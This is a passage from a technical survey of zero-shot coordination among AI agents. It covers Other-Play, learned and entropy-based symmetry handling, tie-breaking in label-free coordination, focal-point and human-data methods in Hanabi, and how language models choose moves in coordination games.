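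This fix also fails with the 0.9 lever. The player who moves second assumes that the other pulled a lever at random, so each lever that pays 1 is worth 0.1 to her and the 0.9 lever is worth 0.09. She chooses among the nine levers that pay 1, the first player does the same, and they score 1/9 on average. Higher levels don't help, because a player at each level expects a partner who avoids the 0.9 lever. Other-Play solves this game because it averages over the ways a partner might break the symmetry, which Off-Belief Learning does not do.

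### Learning which conventions are interchangeable

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and finding them can be very hard in a large task. Some conventions are also interchangeable in practice without being related by an exact symmetry. For example, matching on one action might earn a reward of 1 immediately, while matching on another earns 1 a step later. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't a symmetry of the task. But both earn the same total, and separate training runs may settle on different ones.

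*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a looser definition. A renaming of actions and observations is an expected return symmetry if it turns every policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one. The paper applies this definition to policies that occasionally try every action, because otherwise a renaming could qualify even if it scrambled situations that optimal play never reaches. Every exact symmetry qualifies, and so does the swap in this example.

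Agents can learn these symmetries by playing. The designer trains several policies by self-play, freezes them, and searches for renamings that keep their scores as high as possible. Other-Play then uses the best renamings instead of the designer's list. Each designer does this separately, starting from their own policies.

In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues used independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent learns from its own observations. By itself, it scored 4.02 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 with Other-Play and all 120 recolourings, and 21.64 with only 11 learned symmetries. The self-play score fell slightly, from 24.04 to 23.74. The 8.61 is far below the 22.07 that Other-Play scored in 2020, which suggests that much of Other-Play's success depends on the underlying learning method.

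The self-play score fell much more in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which players act at the same time. Learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from about 162 to 28. An agent trained this way has to be compatible with many versions of its partner, so it may have to abandon a very good convention because another, equally good one exists. This makes the method a poor choice for a team that will only play together.

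The approach also depends on the policies it learns from and considers only renamings of actions and observations. In a two-round game with three levers, it recovered all six ways of reordering the levers and the familiar solution of switching to the unused lever after a mismatch. With only two levers, renaming can't remove the ambiguity.

### Training with more randomness

Designers often give agents a small bonus for choosing at random, so that they don't settle on one way of playing before trying others. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger bonus can make separately trained agents compatible without a list of the task's symmetries.

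The bonus is a weight α times the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which training can settle at only one point. Training that continuously follows the exact direction of improvement reaches that point from any start. The researchers originally claimed the same for the noisy, separate steps of real training, but found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer it as a conjecture.

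A unique resting point has to respect every symmetry, for the same reason that a rule with a single answer can't favour one of two identical restaurants.

In one of their examples, two players choose simultaneously and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on action 1 or 2 and earns 2, but agents paired from different runs earn 2 or −2 with equal probability, an average of 0. With α = 1.2, which is above the threshold, every run reaches a policy that chooses actions 1 and 2 about 28 per cent of the time each and action 3 about 44 per cent of the time. This earns only about 0.69 on average. After training, the designer can make the agents always take their most likely action, so that both choose action 3 and earn 1.

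The same method works very well in Hanabi. The table shows Forkel and colleagues' results for independent PPO with the same network and two bonus weights. The larger weight was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, larger α | Cross-play, larger α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
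| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network raised the two-player cross-play score to 24.46 and the five-player score to 23.59. The previous two-player record was 24.30, set by a variant of Off-Belief Learning. The improvement is small, but the method is much simpler. A two-player training run took more than 40 hours, while six levels of Off-Belief Learning took more than 240 hours on the same hardware.

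These agents still use conventions, but separate runs find the same ones. They must be reading conventional meaning into each other's actions, because they score well above the 20.92 points that Off-Belief Learning reached with grounded play alone. In two-player Hanabi, giving up the conventions that differ between runs lowers the score very little.

The method uses only the task's rewards and observations, but the designers have to agree on more than using high entropy. Two-player Hanabi agents trained with different weights on the entropy bonus were almost perfectly compatible when both weights were high and close together. Networks without memory needed much higher weights than networks with memory. The bonus must also reward randomness only at the current step, because if it counts later randomness, agents may break a symmetry to reach situations with more options.

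Training with high entropy can miss policies that do well only if both agents carry them out reliably. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the pet game, ending the game still earns 1. When showing Bob the pet reduces the reward by 3, the method finds the best symmetric policy, in which Alice shows him the pet and they earn 7. When it reduces the reward by 8, the same policy could still earn 2. But the randomness needed to stop the agents from using the light as a code makes Bob too unreliable for showing him the pet to be worthwhile, so Alice learns to end the game for 1. Other-Play can still find the better policy because it rules out the code without making Bob unreliable. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy bonus was so large that the agents barely learned to play.

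## When the structure of a task leaves a tie

Other-Play leads separate designers to compatible agents only if a single policy has the best Other-Play score. Hu and colleagues assumed there was only one such policy when they argued that no shared method could do better. Treutlein and colleagues defined the problem exactly and found a game with two levers and two rounds in which two incompatible policies tie for the best score.

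### Training on renamed copies

In the label-free coordination problem, two designers agree on a learning algorithm, and each will supply one agent for the same task. Each designer receives her own copy of the task, in which the numbers that label the states, actions, observations and agents have been shuffled at random. She trains a pair of agents on her copy, keeps one and discards the other. The two remaining agents are then translated back to the original numbering and play one episode of the task together.

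Write σ for the learning algorithm, D₁ and D₂ for the two copies, and f₁ and f₂ for the translations back to the original task. The algorithm's score is

U(σ) = E [ J( f₁(π)¹, f₂(ρ)² ) ],

where π is the pair that σ produces on D₁, ρ is the pair that it produces on D₂, and the superscripts show which agent each designer keeps. E is the average over the random copies, the random translations and the randomness of training. The best algorithm is the one with the highest U. A habit such as "always pull lever 2" doesn't help, because lever 2 in one copy may be lever 1 in the other.

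Treutlein and colleagues also allowed renamings to swap the agents, which the 2020 version of Other-Play did not. This can make randomising necessary. In one of their examples, two interchangeable agents earn 1 if they choose different actions, lose ½ if both choose action 1 and lose 1 if both choose action 2. A designer would like to give each agent a different action, but nothing distinguishes the agents. If she tries, the renaming makes each agent equally likely to end up with either action, and they average 1/8. They average 1/7 if each independently chooses action 1 with probability 4/7.

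### Repeat or switch

In the two-stage lever game, two agents play two rounds. In each round, each agent pulls one of two levers, and they earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

In the first round the levers are indistinguishable, so the agents can only choose at random. They match half the time.

If they don't match in the first round, they still have nothing to tell them apart, so each must repeat her first choice with the same probability p. They match in the second round only if one repeats and the other switches, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most ½, so their average reward in the second round is at most 0.

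If they match, they can be certain of matching again, but there are two ways to do it. Both can repeat the lever that worked, or both can switch to the other one. Switching is just as reliable as repeating because there is only one other lever. Either convention earns, on average,

½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = ½.

An agent who repeats will always miss in the second round if her partner switches after a match. Together they average

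½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −½.

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent repeats after a match** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Agent switches after a match** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The designers still have a coordination problem, because they must now agree on a convention instead of a lever, and the two conventions have the same payoff.

Other-Play can't choose between "repeat" and "switch". Renaming the levers changes neither convention, so each works perfectly with every renamed version of itself and gets the full score of 0.5. Other-Play never tests an agent that repeats with a partner that switches. If half of all training runs produce each convention, agents from different runs average 0, the same as if they chose at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an algorithm that sometimes learns one convention and sometimes the other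 still maximises the Other-Play objective, but isn't optimal in the label-free coordination problem.

Goyal and Janssen had found a similar ambiguity in repeated games, where players who have matched once can either repeat or alternate. As in those games, the number of options matters. With ten levers, no tie remains, because repeating is the only safe plan after a match, and after a miss the agents do best to choose at random between the two levers they have already pulled. The average total is −0.7.

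Harsanyi and Selten's theory does worse in this ten-lever game, if one translates it into their framework. Their symmetries can rename the levers separately in each round, which rules out precedents, so the agents have to guess both times and average −1.6. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that this framework has too many symmetries and Other-Play has too few. They suggest looking for a concept in between that would leave no ties but still let agents use what happened earlier.

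They also suggest that ties may explain why, in Hanabi, the basic version of Other-Play scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play. The agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card" fits this explanation. But adding the prediction task reduced the gap to about two points without changing the symmetries. So even if ties are the cause, the training method strongly influences which of the tied policies agents learn.

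### A shared random function

The designers could break the tie by agreeing on how to rank the policies. This is hard because the ranking must give the same result on both copies of the task. Starting training from the same random numbers isn't enough, because the renaming changes the data that the learning program receives, which probably has the same effect as starting from different random numbers.

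Treutlein and colleagues proposed Other-Play with tie-breaking, in which each designer follows these steps:

1. Train several pairs of agents with Other-Play.
2. Have each pair play 2,048 practice episodes under random renamings, and record the actions and rewards.
3. Remove the names from each record by numbering the levers in the order in which they first appear.
4. Feed the records into a neural network with random weights, which turns each one into a number, and keep the pair with the highest average.

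For example, suppose both agents pull lever 2 and then both pull lever 1. After step 3, the record shows lever 0 followed by lever 1. A designer whose copy numbers the levers the other way round gets the same record. If both agents had repeated their first choice, the record would show lever 0 twice. The network can therefore distinguish repeating from switching without the levers' original numbers. It also averages over both orderings of the agents.

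This network's ranking comes from its random weights, not from training. The designers share only the random seed that sets those weights, so that both use the same ranking.

The proof that tie-breaking is optimal first shows that no shared algorithm can score higher than the best Other-Play score, because the random copies shuffle the agents' policies in the same way that Other-Play does. It then shows that tie-breaking reaches this limit, which is 0.5 in the two-stage lever game, because both designers select the same convention. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that using tie-breaking is an equilibrium, so a designer can't gain by switching algorithms if the others don't. The proof assumes a ranking that always has a single winner among the tied policies and gives renamed versions of a policy the same value. In practice, each designer's candidates must also include the winning convention.

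To test the method, the researchers trained 320 policies for each of two games and divided them into ten sets of 32, as if they came from ten designers. They repeated the comparison with 20 different random networks. In the two-stage lever game, the policies split 50.9 to 49.1 per cent between the two conventions. The table shows the average cross-play score for different numbers of candidates. With one candidate, a designer has nothing to rank, so that column shows the score for ordinary Other-Play.

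| Candidates per designer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage lever game | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asymmetric lever game | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

Eight candidates are plenty in the two-stage game because, when both conventions are equally common, the chance that all eight follow the wrong one is 1 in 256.

Treutlein and colleagues think repeating a successful choice is the more reasonable convention, but only 4 of the 20 random networks ranked it higher. Under the other 16, every designer's agents would have abandoned the lever that had just worked and scored just as well.

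### The tie-breaker is a convention too

Designers who can't agree on "lever 2" can instead agree on a random seed, which is just as arbitrary and works for many tasks at once. Zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude such agreements. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their own formal problem, the label-free problem, does not capture the aim of the research, because an optimal solution to it can rely on an agreement like this.

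They still see some uses for tie-breaking. A central authority could recommend a ranking to all designers, which might help where joint training is impossible. A ranking could also reflect a preference the designers already share. A preference for simple policies, for example, would favour repeating.

Designers have to agree on Other-Play just as they do on a shared seed, but a shared seed is worse because a designer could work out reasons to adopt Other-Play by herself. She might also think of "repeat what worked" by herself, but two designers would hardly ever arrive at the same random weights independently.

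A better ranking won't always help, because all the tied policies may be arbitrary. The asymmetric lever game, for example, has three levers and three rounds, and each agent sees the other's previous choice. In the first two rounds, the agents earn 1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 otherwise. In the third round, they earn 1 if agent 1 pulls lever 3, whatever agent 2 does.

Agent 1 has an extra job in the final round, so the agents are no longer interchangeable. If they fail to match in the first round, a policy can therefore have one particular agent switch while the other repeats, which guarantees a match in the second round. The agents average 0 in the first round and earn 1 in each of the others, for a total of 2.

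Either agent could be the one to switch after a miss, and after a match both can repeat or both can switch, so four conventions have the same score. In the experiment, 43.75 per cent of the policies had agent 2 switch after a miss and both agents repeat after a match. The other three conventions each accounted for between 16 and 21 per cent. One could break the tie by choosing the most common convention, although a different training program might produce different shares.

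Treutlein and colleagues would prefer the agents to choose at random after a miss, as they do in the two-stage game, because agent 1's job in the third round is no reason for either agent to give way in the second. That policy averages 1.5. An algorithm that is optimal in the label-free problem must score 2, so it can never learn the policy they prefer.

The sensible choice here is a matter of judgement. The extra job makes agent 1 stand out, but it doesn't indicate what she should do. Some people might find it natural for her to stay put, while others might expect her to take charge and switch.

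### Ideas and implementation details

Treutlein and colleagues proposed a different rule, under which designers can agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes her own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task. Because the ideas have to work across many tasks, the designers can't tailor them to one.

The researchers acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they left it to others to make the rule precise. One hard case is the bonus for random choices, whose weight is a parameter that the rule forbids designers to share. Forkel and colleagues compared two weights in two-player Hanabi, and separately trained agents were almost perfectly compatible only with the higher one. "Reward randomness much more than usual" sounds like an idea, and sharing it may be enough,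 since the weights don't have to match exactly. But a designer told only to "reward randomness" might reasonably have chosen the lower weight.

A large enough bonus also removes ties without a shared random function, because it leaves training with only one possible result. In the two-stage lever game, that result is for both agents to choose at random in both rounds. If one agent is equally likely to pull either lever, the other has no reason to prefer one, so training can always settle on random choice. Above Forkel and colleagues' threshold, training can settle at only one point, so it must be this one. The agents are then perfectly compatible, but they average 0 instead of 0.5.

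They can also miss a unique option that is better. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two agents earn 3 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, 2 if they both choose action 3, and nothing if their choices differ. A large bonus makes actions 1 and 2 equally likely and action 3 less likely. When the agents then follow their most likely actions, they have to guess between actions 1 and 2, so they earn 1.5 on average. They would have earned 2 every time with action 3.

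A rule against sharing details also has to stop designers from disguising a particular solution as a general principle. Muglich and colleagues show how a designer could do this with Other-Play's list of symmetries. The designer could pick one good policy for a task and define the symmetries as every rearrangement of policies that leaves that policy unchanged. Other-Play would then select that policy in all but trivial tasks, and every designer with the same list would end up with compatible agents. Muglich and colleagues exclude such a list because it works only for the task it was built for. Their own broader symmetries follow from a general definition, but they don't guarantee a single answer, since policies that no symmetry connects can still tie.

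Designers of language-model agents can share principles in ordinary words, as Hayler and colleagues do with what they call coordination-friendly definitions.

### Comparing separate implementations

If designers share only ideas, their programs will differ in many small ways. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether these differences matter for Other-Play in Yokai, using a comparison they call cross-implementation cross-play.

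The underlying learning method was independent PPO. The researchers started with three types of neural network and two weights for the randomness bonus, then varied details such as how the program sets the network's initial weights, limits the size of each update, divides up its data and discounts future rewards. Training each of the resulting 22 implementations with eight random seeds produced 176 policies, and each run took up to nine hours.

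Half of the implementations averaged less than 5 points in self-play, and the researchers discarded them so that incompetent agents wouldn't obscure the comparison. A real designer could do the same, because she can measure self-play without an outside partner. The remaining 11 all used networks with memory.

| Agents paired | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
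| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Wolski and colleagues used each seed only once for each pair of implementations to keep the scores independent. If they had tested every seed against every other, one weak agent would have lowered many of the scores, making the intervals misleading. The precaution was sensible because three of the eight seeds in one implementation produced noticeably weaker agents.

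The result supports earlier studies that compared only random seeds. But it comes from one environment, one base algorithm and one coordination method, and Wolski and colleagues leave open whether it holds for others, such as Off-Belief Learning.

The comparison also can't rule out ties. If chance decides which convention each training run learns, agents from the same implementation fail to coordinate as often as agents from different ones. In the two-stage lever game, ordinary Other-Play would average about 0 in both cases, so there would be no gap to detect.

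## AI agents that use data about their partners or a shared view of the scene

In the two-stage lever game, a designer who knew that her agent's future partner repeats a successful choice could train her agent to repeat too. She could also show both agents the same scene and let them use it to agree on a lever. Both methods can settle choices that the structure of a task leaves open, but the first works only if the partner behaves in line with the data, and the second only if the partner sees the scene in the same way.

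### Programming and learning focal points

Sarit Kraus and colleagues began applying focal points to artificial agents in the 1990s. In *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000), Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster looked for general criteria that agents could use when they can't communicate. Their test case was a pair of robots that had to pick the same object from a small set. The criteria included how unusual, central or extreme an object was. One version of the method used decision theory, which made it easier to account for the agents' payoffs. The other used step-logic, which better captured how hard a solution is to find.

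The simulated robots usually agreed. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, call this unsurprising because two agents that run the same algorithm will reach the same answer. They thought focal points would be more useful with a human partner, who hasn't agreed to any algorithm.

Suppose an agent and a person have to choose the same number from the list 15, 18, 100, 8, 13. Zuckerman and colleagues use four rules:

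- Firstness favours 15.
- Centrality favours 100, which is in the middle of the list.
- Extremeness favours 8 and 100.
- Singularity favours 8 and 100 for their number of digits, 13 and 15 for being odd, and 13 again for being prime.

If each rule is worth one point, 100 scores 3, the numbers 8, 13 and 15 score 2, and 18 scores 0. An agent that only applies the rules therefore chooses 100. Other weights would give a different answer, so the researchers also trained programs to learn the weights from human choices. These programs received only each option's rule scores, not its raw description.

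They tested this in three games, in which people tried to match a stranger's choice of one of three piles of money on a coloured board, one of five election candidates, or one of seven shapes. Programs trained on the raw descriptions predicted a person's choice only slightly better than chance. Training on the rule scores instead raised their accuracy by 28, 22 and 18 percentage points respectively.

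The program that had learned from rule scores kept its advantage when the researchers changed the shape of the board and replaced its colours with black-and-white textures, without retraining the programs. It predicted about 62 per cent of choices, compared with about 45 per cent for the rules alone, while the program trained on raw descriptions did no better than chance. When people could choose any of eight squares on a smaller board, the program with rule scores predicted only 34 per cent of choices, compared with 16 per cent for the program without them.

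### A small sample of a group's behaviour

An agent has an easier problem when it joins a group that has already settled on a convention. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) give the agent a few examples of what group members did in particular situations. These examples may be far too few for the agent to copy the whole strategy, but it only has to work out which equilibrium they come from.

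Training works like ordinary self-play, except that the program adjusts each player's policy πᵢ to increase

average reward + λ × Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where the sum covers the recorded cases in which a group member in that role took action a in situation s. The second term rewards policies that make the recorded actions likely, and λ sets its weight. The rewards then fill in what to do everywhere else.

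A single observation can be enough to change which equilibrium a group reaches. In a simple game, five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. They start with random choices, then take turns, switching only if the other choice would earn them more. If two start at A and three at B, all five end up at B. But if an observation moves one of the three to A before the first turn, all five end up at A.

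The observation should influence only the start of training, though. If the program keeps forcing that player to choose A, the other four can settle on B, which creates an equilibrium that the original game doesn't have. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest reducing λ to zero over time, although a fixed λ of 1 caused no problems in their experiments.

They also proved that observations help in a class of two-player games where the closer one player's policy is to a convention, the closer the other's best response is to it. In these games, if players who repeatedly switch to best responses always converge, starting from the observed actions never leads them away from the group's convention. The right observation also makes some starting points lead to the convention that otherwise would not.

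The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting each other. Self-play produced groups that kept left and groups that kept right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide a newcomer to the right side, but too few to learn to drive by imitation alone.
- **Language.** A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes. Imitation was enough for the speaker, who only has to learn three symbols. A listener also has to learn how to move, and imitation failed badly until it had about a thousand observations. Combining observations with self-play worked with far fewer.
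- **Stag hunt.** Two agents moved around a grid, where a plant was worth 1 to whoever reached it and a stag was worth 5 to each if they reached it together. In ordinary self-play, no pair learned to hunt. With a moderate number of observations of a hunter, agents often did.

In the stag hunt, outside information led to an equilibrium that both players prefer and that self-play almost never finds. But the researchers had to change the payoffs to train an agent that hunts stag, because training with the original payoffs didn't produce one.

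### A model of the partner

Observationally augmented self-play assumes that the group is already in equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that doesn't need this assumption. As Dizdarević and colleagues describe it, the designer first trains a program, h, to imitate people's choices, which is called behavioural cloning. She then treats h as part of the environment and trains an agent to find the policy π that maximises the reward J(π, h).

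Suppose drivers in a town keep left but occasionally drift into the middle. An agent trained by self-play with a few observations would learn to keep left among drivers who never drift. An agent trained with an accurate imitation of the town's drivers would also learn to leave them some room. But to build that imitation, the designer needs enough data to predict how people behave throughout the task, and an imitation can behave strangely in situations its training data don't cover.

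In ad-hoc teamplay, the agent may know nothing about its partner beforehand. Researchers test the agent with a chosen set of partners, so its measured success depends on which partners they choose. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many partners that learned through self-play, including early versions that still play badly. This prepares the agent for varied partners without human data, but people may use conventions that none of those partners learned.

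### Playing Hanabi with imitations of people

The 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge allows a direct comparison of these methods. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from an online platform where people use a shared set of conventions. They used all of these games to build "human proxies" that stand in for human players, but released only 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games.

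Pairs of agents trained only to imitate humans scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of games, and teams of three did so in 66 to 76 per cent. The researchers therefore trained the agents further by self-play, penalising departures from human-like choices. Teams then scored zero in fewer than 1 per cent of games. The two-player agents' most likely action matched the human's 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before.

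The table shows average scores with the proxies from the first leaderboard, in June 2025. Each agent played 1,000 games.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitation | released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
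| Imitation with further self-play | released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation alone | released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitation | full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

In two-player Hanabi, Off-Belief Learning used no human data but beat every method that used the released games. Training a best response to an imitation of human players beat Off-Belief Learning only with the full collection of games, which is about 54 times as large. Data about people can therefore help more than a good general method, but in Hanabi this requires a lot of data.

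Other-Play's median score with two players was 19, more than five points above its average, because many games ended with no points. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 in 100 games per condition. Describing the human conventions to it raised its two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91 but made little difference with three players, where it scored 14.38 without the description and 14.62 with it.

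Scores also depend on which agent stands in for people. Off-Belief Learning at the same level had scored only 16.76 with the imitation agent in Hu and colleagues' 2021 experiments. Dizdarević and colleagues found that their proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had similar information about the cards they played. They acknowledge that the real test would be having people play with the proxies.

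### Hints that resemble their targets

People can often work out what a stranger means without a shared convention. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, give the example of a customer who waves a red hat to ask for strawberries instead of blueberries. They built a game called Hint-Guess to test whether agents could learn to use resemblances like this shared colour.

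Two players, a hinter and a guesser, have five cards each, and every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players can see all the cards, but only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of her own cards, the guesser picks one of his, and both get a reward of 1 if his pick matches the target.

If the target is 2B and the hinter has a 2B, she can show it. Other cases take more reasoning, as in a smaller version with two cards each. Suppose the hinter has 1B and 3C, while the guesser has 1B and 2A. If the target is 2A, the hinter can show 3C, even though it shares nothing with 2A, because the guesser can infer that she would have shown 1B if the target were 1B.

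Ma and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network by ordinary self-play. Most of them treated actions as numbered outputs, with no information about what each action was, such as "show the 2B". These agents did little better than chance with partners from other runs. One network instead received a description of each possible action in the same form as the cards it observed, and estimated the value of that action. It could therefore compare a hint with the target directly.

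Agents with this network fell into two groups, one that matched similar cards and one that matched cards with nothing in common. Agents coordinated almost perfectly with partners from their own group and scored close to zero with partners from the other. The network made similarity easy to detect, but didn't always determine whether agents would match similar or dissimilar cards. Ma and colleagues also paired agents of this design with people, and the agents reached human-level performance without any human training data.

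The resemblance is exogenous. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 on the hinter's cards, but not on the guesser's, changes no payoff, because the reward depends only on the guesser's choice. "Show the most similar card" therefore fails the renaming test, and Other-Play would prevent agents from using it if the designer included this swap among the symmetries. Language models playing Hint-Guess don't always read hints the same way. Hayler and colleagues report a game in which the hinter showed an exact match, but the guesser matched the cards' positions in two sorted lists.

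### Following a partner's attention

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) describes Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), a method that imitates how people follow each other's gaze to an object.

Each agent's neural network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight the network gives each part of an image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra part of its own image. Training uses Other-Play, so the program translates the maps between the agents' renamed versions of the scene.

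An object detector also marks the things that matter for the task, such as cards or apples. If p(e) is the share of an agent's attention on object e, and q(e) is a target that gives more weight to objects the partner will look at sooner, training reduces

−Σ q(e) log p(e).

This is smallest when p equals q, so agents learn to look at the objects that their partners are about to look at.

In the simplest benchmark, agents have seven steps to look around, then each privately picks one of five cards. They earn 1 if they pick the same card. Self-play agents always matched their training partners but did no better than chance (0.2) with other partners. Other-Play agents stayed at chance with both. MATE agents averaged 0.87 with their training partners and 0.82 with others.

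The method needed all its parts, so letting agents see each other's attention was not enough on its own. Without Other-Play, agents went back to private conventions. They scored at chance with independently trained partners if they lacked either their partner's attention map or the training that directed attention to objects.

In the second benchmark, Level-Based Foraging, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples on a grid, and both had to be at an apple to pick it up. In the third, a version of OvercookedV2, only one agent could see the recipe.

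| Benchmark and method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, ordinary self-play training | 0.356 | 0.229 |
| Foraging, MATE | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| OvercookedV2, ordinary self-play training | 167.6 | 104.2 |
| OvercookedV2, MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 |

In OvercookedV2, Other-Play alone scored 116.8 in cross-play. The best version of high-entropy training scored 125.3, with a standard error of 14.4, so MATE's lead over high-entropy training may be due to chance. The agents could also make little use of attention in this game, because their fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of 400 steps, and the overlap was usually small.

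A partner's attention, like a precedent, is endogenous if the modeller includes it in what the agents observe. The rule "Choose the card we are both looking at" then passes the renaming test, because it doesn't refer to colour or position. No card has to stand out from the rest the way a lever with a red arrow would.

But part of the solution still comes from outside. The designer decides what the detector counts as an object, and both agents have to learn to treat attention as a sign of what to choose. The researchers tested MATE only with AI partners. A human partner would have to supply a comparable map, perhaps from an eye tracker, and might not look at things the way the agent expects.

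### The wrong people or a poor convention

Even simple tasks can require a lot of data about people. Zuckerman and colleagues collected about 3,000 choices from more than 275 people for the game with three piles of money, and they warn that their method may be impractical where such data are hard to get. Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic agents needed only 20 observations because they had to distinguish between two conventions and could learn everything else in the simulator.

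More data doesn't help an agent if it comes from people who choose differently from the agent's partners. When Schelling asked 41 people to pick the same square on a four-by-four grid, 24 chose the upper-left corner. Zuckerman and colleagues gave the same problem to 81 students who write from right to left. Forty chose the upper-left corner and 32 chose the upper-right, which had not been a focal point for Schelling's respondents. An agent trained only on Schelling's data would have failed to match more than half of these students.

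Small changes in wording can matter as much as culture. Asked "Heads or tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads, but when the question was "Tails or heads?", 16 of 29 chose tails. In the election game, naming the second candidate Cohen raised the share of Israeli students who chose that candidate from 16 to 27 per cent. Giving the program information about this bias made its predictions more accurate, but the researchers had to know about the bias first.

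A population can also contain groups with different levels of skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports games in which Hanabi players teamed up with strangers, some of them AI agents built from human data. Overall, two of these agents did better with the players than human experts did. The agents tended to do best with non-experts, while human experts had a clear lead with other experts. A single average would hide this difference, which is uncertain because each group played few games.

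Even accurate data can preserve a bad equilibrium. If a group always gathers plants, an agent that joins does best to gather plants too, and it will learn to do so by observing the group. This becomes a problem when many agents learn from the same record. The three-person groups in Al-Ubaydli's experiment often abandoned a poor precedent that computers had set. If two of the three players had been agents trained to follow that precedent, the remaining person could not have moved the group away from it.

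## How language models choose between payoffs and wording

A large language model can play a coordination game without training on it, because it can read a description of the game and reply with a move. The designer of an ordinary learning agent can hide the names of the options or shuffle them thousands of times during training. But a language model needs everything described in words, including the payoffs, so it receives exogenous information with every game.

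### A game made of text

In Hayler and colleagues' experiments, a model reads the rules and rewards, its role, and what has happened so far. Each option has a name and a position in a list, and the description is written in a particular language. The researchers tested two kinds of agents. A text agent plays one role and gets a new prompt for each move. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that plays both roles. The researchers then pair that program's code for one role with a separately written program's code for the other.

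The names of the options can affect a model's choice more than the payoffs do. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four models play the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. The larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were named Cooperate and Defect, even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options Circle and Square, all four models played a noisy mixture of the two. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so this result doesn't show how models choose between equilibria.

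Researchers can separate the influence of payoffs from that of wording by switching which option favours each player, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does with two versions of the battle of the sexes. A model that chooses option A in both versions is probably following the label.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that players who ignore labels in a pure matching game can only choose at random. Models that match more often than chance must therefore be using labels.

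### Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues' main test is Cat and Dog, the hidden-pet game that Hu and colleagues used to illustrate Off-Belief Learning. If Alice signals the animal with her light and the players have no agreed code, Bob's guess earns 0 on average. If she instead removes the wall so that Bob can see the animal, the payoff is 5 for certain. The light is the better choice only if Alice is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob will read it correctly.

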